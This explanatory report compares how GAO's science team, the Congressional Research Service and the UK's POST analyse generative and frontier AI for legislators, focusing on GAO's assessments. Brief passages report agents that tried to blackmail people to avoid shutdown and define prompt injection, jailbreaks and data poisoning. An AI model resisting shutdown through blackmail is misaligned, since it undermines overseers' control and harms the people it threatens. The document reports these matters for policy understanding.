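# How the science offices of the US Congress and the UK Parliament track frontier AI

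## What the three offices are and whom they serve

A legislative science office is a body inside a legislature that analyses science and technology for its members, independently of the government. Two bodies do this work for the US Congress. One is the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal spending for Congress. The other is the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a department of the Library of Congress. The UK Parliament has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). All three write about artificial intelligence (AI), but they differ in scope and size. CRS covers everything Congress legislates on, including science. STAA is one team within an agency of more than 3,000 people, and POST has thirteen permanent staff.

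### Why a legislature keeps its own analysts

In the 1960s members of Congress repeatedly complained that the executive branch had all the experts. Senator Edward Bartlett, introducing a bill for a congressional science office in 1963, objected that committees took advice on a programme from the same scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money once Congress approved it. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said the same year that members had to take a great deal on faith. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies. These speeches appear in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service.

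The argument for the British office is much the same. In *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, Bennett (2026) argues that having its own research helps a parliament correct the imbalance of information between itself and the government, and preserves some knowledge when an election replaces members. Bennett heads POST and so has an interest in the argument, but he also draws on work by others. A systematic review he cites, by Ouimet and colleagues (2023), found that legislators are more likely to use evidence when they know and trust whoever supplies it.

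A government unit can know far more about AI than any of these offices, but it cannot give legislators advice that is independent of the government. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models directly and answers to ministers. POST does no such testing; its staff read the research, interview experts and send drafts out for review. But a committee of MPs questioning the government's AI policy, perhaps including the Institute's own budget and results, needs advice from someone who does not work for the minister giving evidence. GAO has stronger powers than POST to get information from the government, because the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 obliges federal agencies to give it the information it requires. That duty does not extend to private AI developers.

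### From the Office of Technology Assessment to STAA

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 in response to the complaints of the 1960s. Its basic task was to give early indications of the probable good and bad effects of applying a technology. A technology assessment is a study that sets out for policymakers what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy choices it raises. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed OTA, with the director as a non-voting member. Committee chairs and the board could ask for a study, but ordinary members of Congress could not.

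OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in just over two decades. Congress capped its staff at 143 from fiscal year 1985, but the office also relied heavily on contractors. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Supporters found its reports balanced and authoritative, while critics thought they took too long to keep up with legislation. Some critics also thought the agency was biased or listened to only a few people in Congress. In the debate before Congress cut off OTA's funding in 1995, opponents mainly argued that the office was duplicative, since GAO, CRS, the National Academies or universities could do the same work if Congress asked them to.

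Later events do not support that charge very well. The same House leadership that eliminated OTA also cut the staff of GAO and CRS by more than 20%, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* (2026), an issue of a newsletter about how Congress runs itself. GAO began technology assessments only in 2002 and, by the Congressional Research Service's count, produced 16 of them by 2019, fewer than one a year. That is far below OTA's 750 documents, although the OTA total includes workshop proceedings and case studies, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Congress never repealed the law that set up OTA and could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for that purpose in 2019, but the final act provided no money for it.

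Congress built up GAO instead. According to GAO, congressional negotiators encouraged the agency, in their report on the 2019 legislative branch spending bill, to create a new science office, and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, set up STAA in January 2019. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* described STAA as the closest Congress had come to reviving OTA in 24 years, but argued that Congress still needed more expertise. Unlike OTA, STAA answers to the Comptroller General and has no board of legislators over it.

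In 2018 Congress, through CRS, ordered an outside review from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises public bodies on how to run themselves. People often mention this review alongside STAA. The Academy's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019) is dated 31 October, nine months after STAA opened. The Academy's panel divided the help that Congress needs into six kinds and found gaps in four: shorter reports, consultation, contact with outside experts, and horizon scanning (the search for early signs of developments that may matter later). The panel recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, with a council to coordinate the work.

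The review took no position on whether to bring OTA back. The panel left that option out of its evaluation, reasoning that Congress had been building the same capacity inside GAO since 2002.

GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the agency has substantially closed the four gaps. The evidence is largely a count of output and activity, including 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page briefings since 2019. That is far more than GAO produced before, but it measures only supply, and GAO is assessing its own work.

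### Where CRS and POST came from

CRS is by far the oldest of the three. It began in 1914 as the Legislative Reference Service, a unit of the Library of Congress that looked things up for members. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 gave it its present name and authorised it to hire specialists who could analyse a proposal, judge whether enacting it was advisable, project its results and suggest other ways to reach the same end.

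CRS today is more reticent than that law allows. First Branch Forecast traces the change to the cuts of the 1990s and to a 2004 memorandum in which managers told staff to be "neutral" when speaking in public. Staff complained that this amounted to an order to "take no positions and reach no conclusions". The newsletter advocates reforming CRS and relies a good deal on former analysts and the staff union, so its account gives one side of a workplace dispute. But CRS's own history of OTA shows the same reticence. It lists the choices open to Congress (revive the office, build up another agency, use the National Academies more, or do nothing) and recommends none of them.

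A group of parliamentarians set up POST in 1989. For its first three years it was a charitable foundation outside Parliament, funded by learned societies and scientific foundations. Both Houses took over the funding in 1992, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of such offices, but POST still needed renewal every five years. EPTA dates the decision to make it permanent to 2000, while *Science in Parliament* (2013) dates it to 2001. Either date is about five years after the US Congress closed a science office of its own.

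### Who may ask, and what they get

| | STAA | CRS | POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Government Accountability Office | Library of Congress | House of Commons Research and Information Team; serves both Houses |
| Staff | 49 in 2019; 129 in July 2022; 175 projected for 2025 | About 596 in June 2026, across all subjects | 13 permanent staff in 2026, plus about 30 PhD fellows a year for three months each |
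| Who may ask for work | Committees and individual members of Congress; STAA also starts some studies itself | Committees, members and their offices | Members of both Houses, their staff and parliamentary teams can suggest topics |
| Main products | Technology assessments, two-page Science & Tech Spotlights, trend papers, audits of federal agencies | Reports, bill summaries, memoranda, briefings | POSTnotes (briefings of up to 3,600 words), shorter briefings, horizon scans, introductions to experts |
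| Recommends action? | Yes in audits; technology assessments offer policy options | No; compares alternatives | No |
| Open to the public | All unclassified reports, some after a delay of up to 30 days | Reports | Briefings |
| Out of public view | Informal consultations | Memoranda and answers to individual offices | Answers to questions about briefings |

In the staff row, the figure of 175 for STAA is a projection published by GAO. GAO as a whole has since shrunk, from 3,556 full-time posts in fiscal 2025 to 3,353 in fiscal 2026, according to the acting Comptroller General's budget testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027* (Brown, 2026). GAO's July 2026 organisation chart still listed STAA as one of the agency's mission teams (GAO, 2026). The CRS total comes from Citizen Portal's summary of a June 2026 hearing. About 400 of the CRS staff are policy analysts and attorneys, according to Legis1, and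 only some of them work on science.

The three offices also differ in how they deal with the people who make requests. At GAO, a member of Congress writes to the Comptroller General, and GAO takes work in a fixed order: first what Congress or a committee has formally mandated, then requests from party and committee leaders, then those from individual members. GAO's 2017 Congressional Protocols set out this order and commit the office to accepting or declining a request, generally within ten business days. Help that takes five staff days or less doesn't require a letter.

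GAO as a whole spends at least 95% of its resources on requests and mandates, but STAA often begins technology assessments on its own initiative so that one study can serve several committees. Its 2023 assessment of fusion energy went to four committees and eight interested members.

CRS describes itself as shared staff for committees and members. They can ask it questions much as they would ask their own employees, at any stage from the first idea for a bill to the oversight of a law in force.

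Nobody can commission a briefing from POST. Suggestions go onto a long list with ideas from staff and the POST Board, which consists of members of both Houses, outside experts and senior officials. Staff then weigh each topic by how much it would help members' work, how timely it is, what POST's way of working would add, and whether the parliamentary libraries have already covered it or plan to. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the Head of POST make the final choice. POST has room for roughly 30 major briefings a year, so a member with an urgent question usually does better to ask the House of Commons Library, which answers thousands of them in confidence.

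Only GAO makes recommendations, mainly in its audits. By early 2025, STAA had issued 67 audit reports with 210 recommendations, of which agencies had carried out 94. Its technology assessments instead offer policy options, which are possible actions listed with their advantages and drawbacks but not recommended. A 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine had eleven, including giving smaller companies better access to experts on regulation. POST gives neither recommendations nor conclusions of its own, because members of every party have to be able to trust the text.

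### What stays confidential

Anyone can read GAO's unclassified reports free of charge. According to GAO's *The Report Process*, the member who requested a report may delay its release for up to 30 days, while reports mandated by Congress become public at once. If asked, GAO will also disclose who requested a study in progress, unless the work is classified or an investigation. GAO's STAA also gave more than 90 informal consultations on science and technology in 2024, some of them on draft AI bills, but the public record of these is mostly a total and a few examples.

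The Congressional Research Service (CRS) keeps much more of its work out of public view. Its web page carries the reports it has published since 2018 under Public Law 115-141, according to a library catalogue note on a CRS report. Memoranda and replies to individual offices remain confidential. In fiscal 2024, CRS published about 1,000 new reports, updated 1,700 more, wrote 2,500 confidential memoranda and gave 75,000 custom responses, according to figures First Branch Forecast took from the annual report. The count of custom responses probably makes the hidden part look larger than it is, since a former analyst, Kevin Kosar, wrote in 2015 that CRS spent much of its time on requests from constituents. The memoranda are a fairer comparison, and they outnumber the new reports by more than two to one.

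Less of POST's work is confidential, but its staff answer questions about recent briefings in confidence and share them only with a defined group of parliamentary colleagues. A gap in any of the three offices' published lists is therefore weak evidence that members had no advice on a subject, and for CRS it is hardly evidence at all.

### Words for AI and for the future

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, code or other content from patterns learned in training data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a 2023 briefing on frontier AI may describe no system that still counts as frontier in 2026. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through other software or devices to reach a goal. For example, a chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent can also compare the fares and book the train. The categories overlap because developers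 commonly build agents around generative models, including frontier ones.

Statements about the future also come in several kinds, which readers easily confuse. A *forecast* is a statement that something will happen, or how likely it is, by a stated time. An invented example is "there is a 60% chance that a country's data centres will use more than 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030." In 2031 anyone can check whether they did, and enough such forecasts let people judge how good the forecaster is.

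A *projection* is a future value calculated from stated assumptions. Suppose data centres used 200 terawatt-hours in 2025 and their use grows by 15% a year. In 2030 they would use 200 × 1.15⁵, or about 402 terawatt-hours. At 10% a year, they would use about 322. An analyst can calculate both figures without predicting which growth rate will occur. If actual use in 2030 is 300, both assumed growth rates were too high, but the arithmetic was still right.

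A *scenario* describes one possible future, which need not be the most likely. In one scenario, grid connections run years late, operators build their own gas plants and more efficient chips keep demand near 250; in another, none of this happens. A *horizon scan* is done earlier and is less precise. It might list data-centre electricity among the issues likely to reach legislators within five years, perhaps because planning disputes have begun in a few places. It usually includes no probability.

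The legislative offices are wary of forecasts. GAO's *As Technology Reshapes the World, We Keep Congress Informed of Emerging Trends* (2025) says the agency cannot predict technological advances and can only help Congress prepare for them. Projections can be harder to distinguish from forecasts. An analyst who shows members both growth rates has given them a projection. If she prints only the 402 figure and describes it as what the country should expect, she has made a forecast, which someone should check in 2031.

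## How GAO assesses generative AI for Congress

GAO published its first briefing on generative AI in June 2023 and followed it with technology assessments and audits. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) describes the procedure for the assessments. The agency wrote it mainly for its own staff and revised it after a year of public comment.

### From request to publication

The generative AI series began with a letter to GAO from two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Gary Peters, around mid-2023. They asked for a detailed study of the technology's potential harms, including environmental harm, and of ways to reduce them, according to *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025), published by Markey's office.

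GAO split the work into a series of assessments and one audit of federal agencies, which it announced in an early project entry, *Generative AI Technology Assessment*. The entry listed three questions about the commercial sector: which technologies make generative AI tools possible, what practices and constraints companies consider when they develop and release them, and how companies collect, use and store training data. GAO addressed the first question in a June 2024 report and the other two in a report that October. In April 2025, it covered the harms that the senators had asked about.

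Before a team starts, senior managers meet to accept the job and judge how risky it is. The team then discusses the scope with the requesters and explores the subject through a preliminary literature search, early interviews and GAO's past work. Teams should write down what they leave out, because the scope limits what they can conclude. In an endnote to the October 2024 report, for instance, GAO states that it considers only models' ability to generate text.

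Next the team draws up a design matrix, a table that lists the information needed for each research question, its sources, the method and the limitations. For the question of how developers test their models, the row might list company interviews and published documents as sources, and note as a limitation that the companies are describing their own work. Senior managers have to approve the plan at a second meeting.

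Most of the evidence comes from documents and people. A literature review can be simple background reading or a systematic search with fixed rules for recording what each study found. Interviews are fairly quick to prepare and help explain how and why something happens, but GAO warns its teams against generalising from a few of them. Surveys are better for measuring how common a view is. For a 2020 assessment of 5G wireless networks, GAO sent a questionnaire to 146 stakeholders. GAO sends federal agencies a formal letter of notice, and unlike private companies, they have to answer.

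GAO also meets with groups of experts, often early enough to shape the work. Since 2001 it has had a contract with the National Academies to help find these experts. It picks people from different sectors and backgrounds, and later sends them the draft. This is a good way to catch technical errors. It probably does less to expose an assumption that everyone involved shares, although GAO tells its teams to look for people who disagree.

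If an assessment is to include policy options, the team must first define a policy objective that does not favour a single course of action. In a 2020 assessment of AI in health care, the objective was to identify what could maximise the benefits and reduce the problems of tools that help doctors care for patients. The team then compares possible actions on points such as cost, legal implications, ease of implementation and the risk of unintended consequences, but GAO does not allow it to rank the options overall. Some assessments have no policy objective and therefore no policy options.

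GAO's own specialists then review the draft's methods and legal basis. The team identifies a source for every piece of information, and an analyst from outside the team verifies the sources. Agencies and outside experts comment, and the team revises the text before GAO publishes it. The source check is stricter than most research gets, but it mainly tests whether the text matches the evidence. If a developer told GAO that it tests its models for dangerous abilities, the analyst can confirm that the developer said so, but not whether the tests are any good. That question comes up repeatedly in the generative AI reports.

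### The first three publications

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), a two-page briefing published on 13 June, preceded the series. It covers the technology behind systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. GAO thought such systems could be useful in education, government, medicine and law. But they can also produce hallucinations (false statements that seem credible), and people can use them to create false information on purpose. GAO's blog post *Artificial Intelligence's Use and Rapid Growth Highlight Its Possibilities and Perils* added other concerns, including cyberattacks, chemical weapons and the copying of authors' and artists' work.

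GAO published the first report in the series, GAO-24-106946, in June 2024. The report examined what generative AI is and how companies were developing it. GAO interviewed eight developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. It also read their technical documents and searched the literature from 2022 to 2024.

Much of the result is a primer on how generative AI works. Generative systems use larger and more complex models than older AI systems, which mostly classify or predict, and need far more training data, from millions to trillions of data points. GAO explained the main designs, including the transformer, which tracks relationships between words, and diffusion, which makes an image by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. It attributed the technology's rapid progress to plentiful data, new ways of refining a model's answers, and computing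 power. Training one large model could take tens of thousands of processors running for months and cost several hundred million dollars.

GAO also told Congress that large models may have abilities that nobody would predict from smaller ones. This matters to legislators because a developer may not know what a model can do until it has built it. GAO mentions only in an endnote that some experts attribute these apparent leaps in ability to the choice of measure. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden.

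In its June report, GAO wrote that frontier models may carry greater risks related to fact-checking and awareness of context than other general-purpose models. Four months later, GAO reported that several developers were testing their models for much more serious risks, including the ability to replicate autonomously and to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The report also lists 25 models from seven of the companies and surveys possible uses in software engineering, business, education and health care. GAO took these uses from the literature and said it had not confirmed the capabilities or judged how mature the applications were. Its main finding was that the benefits and risks of many applications were still unclear.

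The October 2024 report, GAO-25-107651, examined what developers do to make their models safe, where those efforts fall short, and what data they use for training. GAO relied on the same eight companies and their published documents, along with attack research from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Outside experts commented on the draft.

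GAO found that developers commonly use five practices. They run benchmark tests, which are standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Mixed teams of engineers, lawyers and subject experts review models before release. Developers also write privacy and safety policies, watch for misuse after release, and use red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to look for weaknesses.

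Each practice has gaps, and GAO described several. Benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. The lack of agreed standards for evaluation makes results hard to interpret. One expert told GAO that developers may not use mixed review teams for all their models. Red teams can miss a weakness or find one that the developer then fails to fix.

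Attackers can manipulate a generative AI model through its prompts or its training data. In prompt injection, a user enters text that changes how the model behaves. A jailbreak is a prompt injection meant to bypass the model's safeguards. Experts told GAO that such attacks do not require advanced programming skills. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the data used to train a model. This is difficult to detect because training sets are so large, and models trained on public websites are especially vulnerable.

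GAO learned rather little about training data. Developers said they use public material from the internet, data licensed from other companies, and data from users. They would not give details beyond their published documents, and they regarded the rest as proprietary. They also had not disclosed how much copyrighted material they had used. One expert said developers had become less open about training data over time.

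### What companies' own accounts can establish

Interviews with developers are reasonable evidence of the industry's usual practices, at least as stated. Eight companies, several of them direct competitors, described much the same methods, and their published documents were consistent with what they said. The accounts are also fairly credible when they admit weaknesses. Developers acknowledged that their models can give false answers, show bias and remain open to attack. They have little reason to invent such faults, although a general warning to users may also protect a company from blame.

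These accounts cannot establish whether the practices work, and GAO wrote that it "did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices". If one company's red team found nearly every serious flaw and another's found half, both companies could truthfully tell GAO that they employ a wide range of experts and test for cyber and biological risks. The difference would appear only in the test results or in what happened after release.

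The problem is worse for training data, because GAO could not even examine the process. A developer might have an excellent policy for removing personal information but apply it badly. GAO wrote that, without details of how the companies select and filter their data, it could not judge whether their procedures were effective.

All eight companies in GAO's study had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage the risks of AI. That made them obvious choices for a study of good practice, but developers that made no such commitments may well be less careful. GAO's list of common practices is therefore best read as describing only these leading American and British companies.

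GAO used outside experts and published research to check what companies told it, and many of the report's more critical remarks come from these sources. This is better than relying on company statements alone, but the experts often lacked access to the companies' private information, so Congress still has to rely on outsiders' judgement of the companies' work.

In 2026 GAO also tested the models themselves, auditing four commercial chatbots and finding their safeguards against misuse insufficient. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* names April Gamble and Kevin Walsh as the audit's authors. Walsh works in GAO's Information Technology and Cybersecurity team rather than STAA.

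### Environmental and human effects

GAO gave its fullest answer to the senators' original question in April 2025, in GAO-25-107172. STAA led this assessment, which ran from November 2023 to April 2025 according to GAO's project entry *Artificial Intelligence*. The team examined how generative AI affects the environment and people, and what policymakers could do about those effects.

GAO's main finding on the environment was that information is lacking. The summary of *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that generative AI uses significant amounts of energy and water, but that companies generally do not publish the details. Most existing estimates cover the electricity used to train a model and the resulting carbon emissions. Few cover water, and nobody could say what share of data centres' electricity goes to generative AI. GAO also quoted an outside forecast of total data-centre demand,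 but it does not separate generative AI from other uses.

One figure in the report shows how limited the evidence was. GAO cited an academic estimate that training one model could consume a quarter of the water in an Olympic swimming pool, according to *GAO suggests policy reform to mitigate generative AI's human, environmental risks*, an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop. That would be roughly 600,000 litres. Because the estimate covers only the training of one model, a member of Congress could not use it to work out how much water the industry uses or whether this is a problem in her own state.

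GAO named five risks and challenges for people, including unsafe systems, poor security, loss of privacy and a lack of accountability. Under unsafe systems, it raised the possibility of a loss of control, and gave examples such as a system that threatens its users with blackmail or claims to be spying on them. Safety researchers usually use the term more broadly, to mean that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. GAO added that limits in testing methods may prevent accurate predictions of what a system can do.

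In this report, the third in the series, GAO wrote that it was difficult to make definitive statements about the risks because the technology was changing quickly and developers kept some key technical information private. It had described the same lack of disclosure as an obstacle six months before. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, quoted the passage in which GAO explained that, without the training data, independent researchers find it hard to study why a model behaves as it does.

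Unlike the first two, this report includes policy options. To address environmental effects, policymakers could improve data collection and reporting, encourage more efficient models and hardware, or maintain current efforts. To address effects on people, they could encourage developers to use existing frameworks for managing AI risks, support shared best practices and standards, or maintain current efforts. GAO listed drawbacks for every option. For example, companies may refuse to release information they regard as proprietary, and generative AI's energy use will become harder to measure as developers build it into other products.

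The listed options are more connected than they look. GAO observed that methods to reduce environmental effects may depend on better data from industry. If so, better reporting is the natural first step, because a legislator who only encouraged efficiency might be unable to tell whether it was working. GAO's rules prevent it from ranking the options, so it leaves readers to work out this order.

GAO did not endorse any of the six options, and two of them were to do nothing new. Journalists still tended to present the options as advice. FedScoop's headline described GAO as suggesting policy reform, and MeriTalk called the options recommendations. A member of Congress who quotes any of them as GAO's advice is making the same mistake.

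### Generative AI in twelve federal agencies

The fourth report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-25-107653, July 2025), is a performance audit, so government auditing standards applied to it. Directors from STAA and from Information Technology and Cybersecurity jointly signed it. The report examines how federal agencies were using generative AI, what difficulties they faced and how they were dealing with them. It covers twelve agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Veterans Affairs.

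GAO's evidence of how agencies use AI comes from inventories that they must submit to the White House budget office. Each entry describes a use case, a task for which the agency uses or plans to use AI. The Department of Defense is exempt, which left eleven agencies in the count. Their total AI use cases nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative AI use cases rose about ninefold, from 32 to 282.

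About 61% of those 282 were for internal support, such as drafting text, finding information and summarising reports. Others were more specialised. The Department of Health and Human Services had a system that searches publications for signs of poliovirus in places previously thought free of it, and the immigration service was developing one to translate documents.

The ninefold rise is good evidence that agencies' interest in generative AI was growing quickly, but Congress cannot tell from it how much agencies were using the technology. Of the 282 cases, 159 (56%) had not yet reached testing. In 84 of these, an agency had only described a need, and the other 75 were in acquisition or development. The remaining 123 cases include systems that agencies had already retired. An inventory also counts a small pilot and a tool for thousands of employees as one case each.

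GAO could check this evidence much more closely than developers' accounts. Its analysts looked for duplicate and missing entries and asked each agency to confirm which cases involved generative AI. Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so GAO classified that department's cases from its own reading of the inventory. GAO judged the data reliable enough for a general overview. Still, the benefits in the report are mostly ones the agencies expected, described in their own words.

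Officials at ten of the twelve agencies said that existing federal policy, such as data privacy policy, could hinder their adoption of generative AI. Eight had trouble getting the computing power or other technical resources they needed, seven cited funding as a difficulty, and six found it hard to hire and train staff. The rules were also changing during the audit. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the previous president's main executive order on AI, and in April the budget office replaced its guidance to agencies. All twelve agencies told GAO they were working to meet the new requirements.

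Agencies also told GAO which guidance they had used, and some of it came from Congress's own offices. The Department of Energy had relied on a CRS primer about generative AI and data privacy and on GAO's AI Accountability Framework, a guide to managing and auditing AI systems.

GAO sent the draft to fourteen bodies, including the twelve agencies. Three had technical comments, ten had none and the budget office did not respond.

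### The two-page Spotlight on AI agents

A full assessment can take more than a year. In 2019 STAA introduced the Science & Tech Spotlight for members who need a quick introduction to a new technology. Every Spotlight begins with why the subject matters and a few key takeaways, then explains what the technology is, how it works and how mature it is. It then covers opportunities and challenges, and ends with questions for policymakers, but it doesn't include policy options.

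GAO's September 2025 *Science & Tech Spotlight* applies this format to AI agents. GAO says there is no universally agreed definition of an agent, and describes an agent as collecting data from its surroundings, evaluating them and acting. This description covers self-driving cars, which scan the road, plan a safe path and steer.

GAO wrote that agents were then limited to specific purposes such as software development and autonomous vehicles. It expected them to take on more complex tasks in more fields as they improved. Possible benefits included scheduling repairs, handling routine data entry and sending drones to monitor wildfires.

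An AI agent might misunderstand what its user wants, or take unethical action to reach a goal. GAO cites a test in which agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Criminals could use agents for cyberattacks or disinformation, and an agent with access to personal data would be an attractive target for hackers. Many existing tests are unsuitable for agents because they do not cover how an agent interacts with other systems. A model that answers questions well in isolation may still do damage once it can send messages or delete files.

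GAO raised three questions for Congress about AI agents: how to evaluate them before deployment, how to monitor them afterwards, and how they will affect jobs. These are sensible questions for a hearing, but a member who already knows the subject would want more, such as who should evaluate the agents and what that would cost.

The short format leaves little room for evidence. The Spotlight cites one outside source, a 2024 report on AI agents by Helen Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Spotlight does not identify the blackmail test, so readers cannot look up how artificial the situation was or how often the agents behaved that way. GAO states that a Spotlight is not an audit product and that the agency may revise the text as the science advances. Its Chief Scientist, Sterling Thomas, reviewed this one.

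### AI and cybersecurity

GAO published its most recent assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO-27-108458), on 20 November 2026. It again discusses agents and covers how AI has helped attackers, how defenders use AI, what difficulties they have with it, and what policymakers could do. Its contacts include Walsh and Karen Howard, who was an STAA director when she co-signed the design handbook.

The team reviewed literature and agency documents and interviewed people in agencies, universities and companies. It also held a meeting over several days with experts from government, industry and academia. Much of the account of defenders' problems comes from these experts. For the policy goals, GAO also drew on executive orders, national strategies, federal laws and its own High Risk List, which names the areas of government most in need of reform.

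GAO found that AI magnifies traditional cyberattacks by helping people produce convincing fake messages and by making attacks faster and more precise. More recently, attackers have begun using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human involvement. GAO gave two examples from 2026. In one, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In the other, attackers set up AI agents to test whether malicious software could evade security products.

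Both examples come from industry reports. Security companies see many attacks first-hand, but they also sell protection and choose which incidents to publicise. Two cases show that such attacks happen, but not how common they are. The first attack also relied partly on old weaknesses, and better passwords would have stopped much of it, whatever AI the attacker was using.

Defenders have used some forms of AI for decades, for example to analyse network traffic. Generative AI can now help them find flaws in source code and go through large amounts of network information quickly. But the experts at the meeting and in interviews saw many obstacles. Generative AI gives attackers new points of entry and brings problems with privacy and data quality. Organisations struggle with cost, a shortage of AI skills and fitting new tools into existing systems. Several experts also pointed to fragmented regulation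 and too little data sharing.

Perhaps the most important finding is that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in cyberattack or defence. Several developers told GAO in 2024 that they tested their models' cyber capabilities, but there is no agreement on which tests to use or what a given result means.

Suppose two companies each claim that their AI tool finds 80% of the flaws in a program. One tested its tool on famous old flaws, which the model had probably read about in training, and the other used new flaws that its engineers had planted. An agency choosing between the tools would learn very little from comparing the two figures. Congress would face the same difficulty if it wanted extra safeguards for models above a certain level of hacking ability, because someone would first have to decide how to measure that ability.

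GAO identified four policy goals and 16 options for reaching them. The options are intended for agencies, standards bodies and industry as well as legislatures.

| Policy goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Address gaps in cybersecurity guidance and practices | Harmonise cybersecurity requirements; improve the sharing of information on threats; close gaps in AI-related privacy risks; improve the use of basic security practices |
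| Address AI-related research gaps | Expand research on safe adoption of AI for cybersecurity; improve research on managing the identities of AI agents; expand environments for testing AI |
| Govern AI tools throughout their cybersecurity lifecycle | Set up a predictable fallback for critical functions; require human authorisation for consequential actions that AI initiates; buy AI products on the basis of risk; validate the output of AI tools before and during deployment; evaluate whether AI tools add value; create a senior role to manage privacy risks; restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it has certification |
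| Enhance the cybersecurity workforce | Sustain skills in current cybersecurity practices; strengthen AI expertise |

Several options directly address the experts' complaints. For example, harmonised requirements address fragmented regulation, and more AI expertise addresses the skills gap. The options on basic security practices and maintaining existing skills have little to do with new technology, and they would help against attackers like the one with the stolen passwords.

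The third goal has the most options, including the strictest. Two of them depend on the distinction between deterministic AI, which follows strict rules and gives predictable outputs, and nondeterministic AI, such as generative models, which may respond differently to the same input. Under the fallback option, an organisation would keep a rule-based tool or a manual procedure ready in case its AI system failed or behaved unexpectedly. This would take little effort for some functions but probably a lot for others, since people have to maintain and practise a procedure they rarely use.

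Requiring a person to approve consequential actions is a harder trade-off. It would prevent an AI tool from shutting down a hospital's network because of a false alarm, but it would also slow the defence against attacks, which GAO reported AI is making faster. A rule might work well if it applied only to actions that are hard to reverse and let the tool block a suspicious message at once.

The option to restrict unpredictable AI until it is certified requires a standard to test against, and there is no accepted standard yet for generative AI's cyber capabilities. If Congress imposed the restriction now, it could amount to an indefinite ban in the functions concerned, or agencies might accept certificates that mean little. Research and better testing environments, which are among the options under the second goal, would have to come first or at least at the same time.

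## How GAO looks ahead with its own methods

GAO's work on generative AI mostly describes the technology as it stood when the team did its research. To look further ahead, the agency has a foresight centre and a report series, *On the Horizon*, on technologies that may matter in ten years. In May 2026 it added a framework for comparing how nations stand in AI. GAO doesn't assign probabilities to future developments in any of this work, which is consistent with its position that it cannot predict technological advances.

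### The Center for Strategic Foresight

Planners use "foresight" to mean working out several ways the future might go so that an organisation can prepare for them. *Strategic foresight in the US Government Accountability Office* (School of International Futures, 2024) traces GAO's interest in foresight to the 1970s, when the agency began hiring social scientists who worked on forecasts and projections. In the mid-2000s David Walker, then Comptroller General, declared foresight a formal part of GAO's work. GAO's trainee executives have attended a foresight boot camp since then.

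The Center for Strategic Foresight is a small panel of outside experts, called Fellows, who advise GAO but do not work in its offices. GAO's web page *Center for Strategic Foresight* lists eight Fellows, with experience in governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. There were nine when GAO launched the Center publicly in September 2019. The website gives 2018 as the founding year, but *U.S. GAO Launches Center for Strategic Foresight* dates the Center to 2017 and the choice of Fellows to 2018, which probably explains the difference. That article appeared in INTOSAI Journal, the magazine of the international association of government audit offices.

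The Center is part of GAO's planning office, not STAA, and mainly advises GAO's own managers. Its charter lets senior officials ask the Fellows for feedback on planning the agency's work, according to Nextgov's *GAO Launches New Unit to Prepare Congress for the Future* (2019). Members of Congress therefore see the Center's effect mostly indirectly, through the subjects GAO chooses to study. For its 2022–2027 strategic plan, GAO consulted the Fellows and others on 12 trends likely to affect government and society over the next 5 to 15 years, and published a paper on each in *Trends Affecting Government and Society*.

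The Center's clearest public contribution on AI is its first conference, in September 2019. One of the two subjects was deepfakes, which are AI-generated video, sound or images that imitate real people. Deepfakes were already in the news, but this was still a good choice, as the conference took place more than three years before ChatGPT made generative AI familiar to most people.

It is hard to say much more about results. The School of International Futures reports a positive impact but concedes that foresight's success is hard to measure, and most of its evidence is a list of the ways GAO uses foresight. The School works in foresight itself, so it had some reason to give a positive assessment. Its most concrete example for AI is GAO's AI Accountability Framework, which STAA produced with the agency's foresight team.

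### Ten years ahead in *On the Horizon*

GAO's *On the Horizon* (2024) covers gene editing, semiconductor crystals grown in space and biodegradable plastics. GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026), published in April, covers neural implants, general-purpose robots and the removal of debris from orbit. Both look about ten years ahead.

GAO's scientists and engineers choose the technologies themselves, looking for ones that are maturing faster than before but may not have attracted popular attention yet. A more common method is to count how often a term such as "neural implant" appears each year and treat a steep rise as a sign of an emerging technology. GAO rejects this method for its own work because it works best for technologies close to maturity and less well for those ten years away. By the time the count climbs, many people have usually noticed the technology already.

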